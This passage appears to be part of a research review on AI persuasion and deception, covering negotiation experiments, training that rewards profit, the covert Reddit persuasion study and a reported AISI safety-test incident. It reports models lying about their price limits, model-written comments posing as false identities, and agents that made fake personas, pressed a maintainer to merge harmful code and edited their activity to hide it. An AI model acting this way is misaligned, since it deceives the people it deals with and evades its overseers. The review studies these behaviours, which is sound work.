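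GPT-5 also bargained with business students at the end of a negotiation course. In 68 deals over the price of a property, it took 60.3% of the surplus. In 40 deals over a job offer, the students took 53.8%, which is not reliably more than half. They had just received coaching for this kind of negotiation.

### Knowing the partner's limit can hurt

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had language models bargain over groceries such as rice, bread and tuna, and varied what each side knew about the other. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and the seller sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a deal was possible. A side that didn't know the other's limit still knew the range it came from.

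Game theory predicts that a side that knows both limits will get most of the surplus when the other side knows only its own. The opposite happened with all five models, each playing against a copy of itself. The table compares a side's share when it knows the partner's limit with its share when neither side knows the other's. Shares are percentages of the surplus, and a failed negotiation counts as zero.

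| Model | Seller, neither informed | Seller, knows buyer's limit | Buyer, neither informed | Buyer, knows seller's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.3 | 28.7 | 52.7 | 31.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.8 | 28.1 | 51.7 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.0 | 32.7 | 49.0 | 36.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0 | 40.8 | 44.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 59.6 | 41.7 | 40.4 | 34.5 |

In every case, learning the partner's limit made the model do worse. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed side gives way to the uninformed side's extreme opening price. An uninformed seller may open near the top of the buyer's possible range, while one who knows the buyer can't pay that much may start lower. Early models failed to use information in Rock, Paper, Scissors, which they played badly even when told their partner's next move, but in bargaining the extra information lowered the models' performance.

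Lying didn't help the informed side either. GPT-5.2 rated honesty from 0 (outright lies about one's limit) to 4 (helpful even against one's own interest), with 2 meaning that a model withheld information without misleading anyone. Informed models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. Outright lies were less common than misleading claims, but in one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that could have accepted $1.32 for a loaf of bread said it couldn't go below $2.30, and sold it for that price.

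### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3 8B, to bargain. The reward was the trained side's share of the surplus. At a price $p$, with the buyer's limit $v_B$ and the seller's limit $v_S$, this is

$$r_{\text{buyer}} = \frac{v_B - p}{v_B - v_S}, \qquad r_{\text{seller}} = \frac{p - v_S}{v_B - v_S}$$

and zero if there is no deal. For each of 64 scenarios at a time, the model made 16 attempts, and training reinforced the attempts that earned more than the others. The reward didn't mention honesty. The researchers trained a buyer against an untrained seller, a seller against an untrained buyer, and one model that played both sides against itself. They ran each version with two training algorithms.

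When only one side was trained, that side captured more of the surplus and became less honest. Under the information conditions used in training, the trained buyer pushed the price down by about 45% of the surplus, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35 points. The trained seller pushed the price up by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the algorithm, and its honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72 points. With the second algorithm, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average. The seller's aggressive bargaining also reduced the share of its negotiations that ended in a deal by 28 percentage points.

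After a model was trained against itself, prices shifted towards the seller in most conditions, rather than towards the even split one might expect. Fewer negotiations ended in a deal. In one condition, the two sides together realised 83.1% of the possible surplus, down from 90.0% before training.

The honesty scores may partly measure tough offers rather than false claims. In one published example, the trained seller writes that it wants "a fair price that benefits both parties" and asks $7.00 for salt, above the buyer's limit of $6.17. The judge gave it 0 out of 4, the score for an outright lie about its limit, although the message makes no claim about a limit. The untrained seller's score also fell by about 0.1 points in some conditions when it faced a trained buyer, even though the seller hadn't changed. The trained side's scores fell much more than that, so training probably did make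 the models more misleading.

It is less clear whether they learned to read their partners. The researchers trained the seller with knowledge of the buyer's limit, but it also raised prices by 33% or 43% of the surplus when only the buyer knew the other side's limit, and by 48% or 49% when neither side did. It seems to have learned to ask everyone for more. The trained buyer did gain more when it knew the seller's limit, but it had also been trained in that condition. These results come from one small model with its reasoning switched off, so they show that rewarding profit can produce dishonesty, but not that it always will.

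### Deception between different models

In most of these negotiations, the researchers let the models decide whether to lie. But in *Inter-Agent Influence*, by Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), two AI assistants arranged a meeting for their users, and the researchers told one of them to secure its preferred time by persuasion, deception or coercion. When they told it to negotiate fairly, it got that time in only 2.7% of runs.

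| Instruction | Got its preferred time | No meeting arranged |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Smith and colleagues scored the preferred time as 1, an acceptable time as 0.5, and an inconvenient time or no meeting as 0. Deception raised the average score by 0.29. Persuasion and coercion raised it much less because so many talks failed.

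The result depended on which models were paired. Persuasion worsened outcomes in five of the six pairings with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, and improved them in seven of the 12 pairings with the other two targets. Sonnet often offered a compromise, which the persuader rejected, ending up with nothing. A persuader that adapted to Sonnet would have accepted, though the persuader's instructions to pursue one particular time may have discouraged this.

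Deception was more dependable, helping in 15 of the 18 pairings and hurting in none. Perhaps a false claim, such as that no other time is free, leaves nothing to compromise on if the target accepts it. Such a claim works on any assistant that can't see the other user's calendar. In the study's other settings, however, the same kinds of influence worked much better on some models than on others, so testing a model against one partner is weak evidence of how well it will deceive another.

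### The sentence where a model commits to a lie

*The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) looks for the moment in a model's written reasoning when it settles on deceiving someone. Its five settings include a card game in which players announce the rank of cards they place face down, a used-car sale with hidden defects, and a job negotiation in which a candidate can invent a better offer from elsewhere. The instructions never ask for deception, but deception gives the model an advantage. A program labels each outcome by comparing what the model did with the facts, such as the cards it actually played.

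The method is to keep the reasoning up to sentence $k$, have the model finish it 50 times, and count how many of the endings are deceptive. If $\hat p(k)$ is that share, then

$$\Delta_k = \hat p(k) - \hat p(k-1)$$

measures how much sentence $k$ changes the chance of deception. Merrill and Srivastava call a rise of more than 0.3 a commitment. Suppose that 10 of 50 endings are deceptive before the candidate writes that it will mention a rival offer, and 40 are deceptive afterwards. The sentence then raises the rate from 0.2 to 0.8 and counts as a commitment.

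On average, such sentences came 57 to 67% of the way through the reasoning. Human readers usually found the reasoning ambiguous just before the sentence, and predicted deception in 78.7% of cases after reading it. But the title suggests a sharper decision than most of the data show. A commitment appeared in 58.2% of deceptive traces for one model, 40.6% and 26.1% for two others, and 16.0% for GPT-OSS 20B. In the rest, the chance of deception may have been high from the start or risen gradually.

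A late commitment means the model could still have gone either way for much of its reasoning, so the deception wasn't simply a fixed response to the situation. It doesn't show that the model was considering what its partner would believe, since a candidate can decide to invent an offer just because a better offer would justify more money. The labels also don't always distinguish deception from error. In a fourth setting, a guide who earns money for every instruction counts as deceptive whenever it recommends a move that isn't on a shortest path through a maze, but a model that misreads the maze would also recommend such moves.

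### Predicting what people will do

Predicting when a particular person will give in helps a bluffer. The training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant may make it worse at this prediction. A *base* model has only learned to continue text, while an *aligned* model has had further training to give answers that people approve of. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models on 10,050 human decisions per model.

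People had made these decisions while playing against language models in four kinds of game with many rounds. They accepted or rejected ways of dividing money, decided whether to believe a seller's claims about a product, haggled over a price, or played the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coordination game. Each model received the rules and the history so far. Shapira and colleagues then read off the probability that it gave to each possible decision, for example

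$$p_{\text{accept}} = \frac{p(\text{accept})}{p(\text{accept}) + p(\text{reject})}$$

and correlated these probabilities with what people did.

| Game | Base model predicted better | Aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing money | 75 | 4 |
| Believing a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Haggling over a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 213 | 22 |

In the games about dividing money and haggling, telling the models to predict what a human would do didn't help the aligned ones. The base models predicted better in 105 of those 108 comparisons, which suggests that the aligned models weren't losing because they gave their own preferred move instead of predicting the person's. The format of the prompt doesn't explain the result either, since base models still won about five to one when both received the same format. The count leaves out about half of the possible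 comparisons, because Shapira and colleagues excluded pairs in which neither model predicted well or in which either gave too little probability to the available decisions.

The pattern reversed when there were no earlier rounds. Aligned models predicted better in single-round games (by about four to one), in choices between lotteries, and in the first round of longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment shifts predictions towards what people ought to do. That works when people behave as textbook theory predicts, but after several rounds they start to retaliate, return favours and respond to their opponent's earlier moves.

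A chatbot's poor predictions in tests of literal theory of mind may therefore understate what its base model learned about people. The same caution applies to nearly all the experiments on persuasion and deception, because they use aligned models. The loss of predictive accuracy is greatest after some history with a particular partner, when a bluffer most needs good predictions. But the study measured each model's immediate answer, and a model that reasons first might recover some of the lost accuracy. The study also didn't test whether base models would bargain or bluff better, and the Rock, Paper, Scissors experiments showed that better predictions don't guarantee better play.

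## Reports from real use

Nearly everyone in the experiments described so far had agreed to take part in a study. The main evidence from outside such studies is a field experiment that the researchers withdrew, an accident during a safety test, and some figures from election campaigns. This evidence is less reliable than the large experiments, but it bears on questions they can't answer, such as whether people listen to a model without being recruited to.

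### The Reddit experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted comments written by language models on the forum. They describe the experiment in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which they later withdrew.

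The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system produced 16 candidate replies, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and one of the researchers' accounts posted the winner.

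| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Fine-tuned on successful comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they discarded posts that were later deleted. These exclusions probably don't explain the models' whole advantage over human comments. If the three groups were about equal in size and every discarded post counted as a failure, the models' overall success rate would still be 6.6%. The personalized comments also did better than 98% of the forum's experienced persuaders, and the generic ones better than 96%.

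The models had an advantage over honest people, however, because they could claim to be anyone. The moderators' public statement, in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found first-person claims to an identity or experience in 42.9%. This figure is approximate because a model did the labelling. Any such claim was false, since a language model has no job, ethnicity or childhood.

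The models' lies aren't clear evidence of unprompted deception. According to *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025), the researchers falsely told the models in their instructions that the users had given informed consent and that there was no need to worry about ethics.

Also, 74.8% of the comments referred to outside sources, such as laws or research. Jaidka and Ahmed cite earlier work in which most human counter-arguments on the forum made no claim to authority. The frequent use of sources would fit the link between factual claims and persuasion in the large political experiments, but Jaidka and Ahmed didn't test whether the comments with sources earned more deltas.

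### Did the inferred profiles help?

The experiment is sometimes cited as a demonstration of personalized persuasion, but the personalized comments hardly did better than the generic ones. With about 159 posts in each condition, they earned roughly 29 deltas and the generic comments roughly 27. The difference and its 95% margin of error are

$$0.180 - 0.168 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.180 \times 0.820}{159} + \frac{0.168 \times 0.832}{159}} = 0.012 \pm 0.083$$

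so the profiles could have lowered the success rate by 7 percentage points or raised it by almost 10. In terms of odds, the estimate is a 9% increase, with an interval from about −39% to +94%. That is compatible with no effect, with the small gain in the large political experiments, and with the 48.7% that Salvi and colleagues estimated for GPT-4. To detect a difference of 1.2 points reliably, the researchers would have needed more than 15,000 posts per condition.

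The comparison has other weaknesses. Authors may have been more likely to delete their posts after one kind of comment than after another, and the draft doesn't break down the discarded posts by condition. It also doesn't report how often the inferred attributes were correct. Even in the generic condition, the models had the author's own explanation of the opinion, which may be more useful than the author's age or location. So the experiment measured only what demographic guesses add when a model already has the person's argument.

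Nobody outside the team can check the result, because the released comments aren't labeled by condition. The researchers have also permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, still considers the experiment informative about real-world persuasion because it was deceptive and unfair. People who use AI to manipulate others won't ask for consent either. That is a good reason to take the comparison with human commenters seriously, but it doesn't make the comparison between the two kinds of AI comment more precise.

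### Objections from the moderators and Reddit

The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They said they would have refused permission because the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. They also objected that the researchers had changed their design without consulting the university's ethics commission, which had approved arguments based on values but not personalized ones.

The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The university at first defended publication, saying that the study yielded important insights and the risks were minimal.

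Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The university then told the news site 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers apologised.

Some of the harm may be to the forum itself. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes a Cornell University researcher who asked whether the forum's users would still trust that they were talking to people.

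### AI agents that tried to deceive people during a safety test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In late July 2026, it was testing whether AI agents, which work through a task over many steps without supervision, could solve a cybersecurity challenge. Some of the agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI published its *Incident Report* in early August.

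AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent deceptive messages to other people. AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

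AISI attributes the deception to the agents' persistence at a difficult task. It never told them to deceive anyone, so the incident is better evidence of unprompted deception than the conversation experiments in which researchers gave a model a side to argue or a secret to keep. But the task was a hacking exercise, and tricking people is a familiar part of hacking. AISI also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it had turned off the developers' filters against misuse.

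It had also made mistakes in some versions of the task, which led agents to believe they couldn't complete the task as intended. These mistakes can't fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

It is also unclear whether the agent knew the people were real; AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed. If the agent took the maintainer for a character in a simulated exercise, its behaviour was closer to lying in a game of Werewolf than to knowingly deceiving a person. The maintainer received the same messages either way, so the uncertainty matters more for judging the agent's intentions than for judging how dangerous it was.

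It is hard to tell from this incident how common such behaviour is. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unauthorised actions, but one agent took most of these actions in a sustained effort. Later agents also found and reused accounts left by an earlier one, so the runs weren't independent. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing, and it plans an outside review by METR, which evaluates AI models. OpenAI said the conditions did not reflect ordinary use, according to Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026).

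The agent adapted to its partners to some extent. It looked up the maintainers before approaching them and changed its story when someone became suspicious, as we would expect from an agent that tracks what other people can see and believe. It also invented supporters and hid evidence after an accusation, but these are standard tricks that a model could have learned from accounts of online fraud, and they didn't work.

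### Why persuasion may not show up in elections

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for political effects of AI persuasion after the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none. We might have expected some, since models out-argued professional canvassers in the study of expert persuaders.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans spent about 90% of it, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli argues that if AI messaging were effective, the polls should have underestimated Republicans instead. This is weak evidence, because many things affect elections and polls, and AI-generated ads are not conversations with a chatbot.

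Figures from text messaging are more relevant. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% of the voters replied. Of those, 10 to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is at most about three in every thousand voters contacted.

Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. The low reply rate supports a narrower conclusion, because a chatbot could be just as persuasive as in the laboratory and still have no visible effect. Suppose that it moves everyone who replies by 3 points out of 100, about as much as the models moved American voters in the study by Lin and colleagues. The average effect on all the voters contacted is then

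$$0.017 \times 3 \approx 0.05 \text{ points}$$

which no poll could detect.

Simon (2026) similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuasiveness is the "easy" part, that getting someone's attention is harder, and that shifting a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but it is modest given how little it costs to generate the text.

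The Reddit experiment fits this explanation. People on r/ChangeMyView ask for counter-arguments, so the models had their attention from the start. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a system that had more difficulty on YouTube, where it posted comments from an account that openly belonged to an AI. YouTube removed many of its first comments, probably as spam. Some of the others started debates, but one user replied only "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis.

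Tadepalli also suggests that people who volunteer for studies hold their views less strongly than other people. This may be true, but in the large British experiments the estimated shifts were larger among people who disagreed at the start, so opposition alone doesn't seem to prevent persuasion.

Another obstacle is that AI messages from opposing sides may cancel out, as Jones and Bergen point out. If two campaigns each move the same voter 3 points in opposite directions, she ends up where she began even though both chatbots had an effect. Most laboratory experiments measure only one side's effect.

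### Influence that would be hard to see

Some influence could escape all of these checks. The Zurich researchers report that during four months of posting, no user raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. Alpert and Adams note that Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, but the order of events is unclear. The public learned about the experiment only because the researchers disclosed it to the moderators.

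This is also a problem for Tadepalli's argument about foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on such operations described five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. But OpenAI could report only operations it had caught, and a successful one might be better hidden. The report is also from 2024, so it concerns much older models.

Chatbots could also influence people without anyone running a campaign. Jones and Bergen suggest that as people come to trust chatbots, the chatbots could gradually shape their beliefs. University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* similarly identifies the scale, speed and coordination of AI content as the main risk, rather than any single message. If a popular chatbot moved all its users slightly in the same direction over several years, researchers would see no late swing before an election and would have no obvious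 group of unaffected people for comparison.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a scenario in which a future AI influences a person's friends and social media as well as the person. The scenario includes no measurements.

The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't justify confidence that such influence exists. It is most convincing for small or slow effects, because it is harder to explain why nobody has found a large one. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments, and rates current AI's persuasiveness somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional.

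### Data that would decide between them

A campaign could settle part of the dispute by randomly choosing which voters its chatbot contacts. But if only 1.7% of those voters reply and each who does moves 3 points, comparing everyone contacted with everyone else would require about 1.5 million voters in each group, assuming that views vary about as much as they did in the British experiments.

It would be much cheaper to send all the voters the same opening message and randomize only those who reply, to either a persuasive conversation or a non-political one. About 450 replies per group would be enough to detect a 3-point effect, which means texting roughly 26,000 voters per group. If the effect were as large as in the laboratory, the main obstacle to persuading voters would be getting their attention. If it were much smaller, the laboratory results would overstate persuasion even among people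 willing to talk. A second survey some months later would show whether the effect lasted.

Studying diffuse influence requires data that mostly belong to AI companies. A company could recruit consenting users, randomly vary how its chatbot answers political questions, and let outside researchers survey them over a year or more. If users' views gradually moved towards the chatbot's answers, that would support the reply, while a large study that found no such movement would support Tadepalli and Simon. Studying covert campaigns would require platforms to release full records of the AI accounts they find, including how many people saw and answered each one. Platforms would also need to plant some AI accounts of their own, with the consent of the communities involved, to estimate how many they miss.
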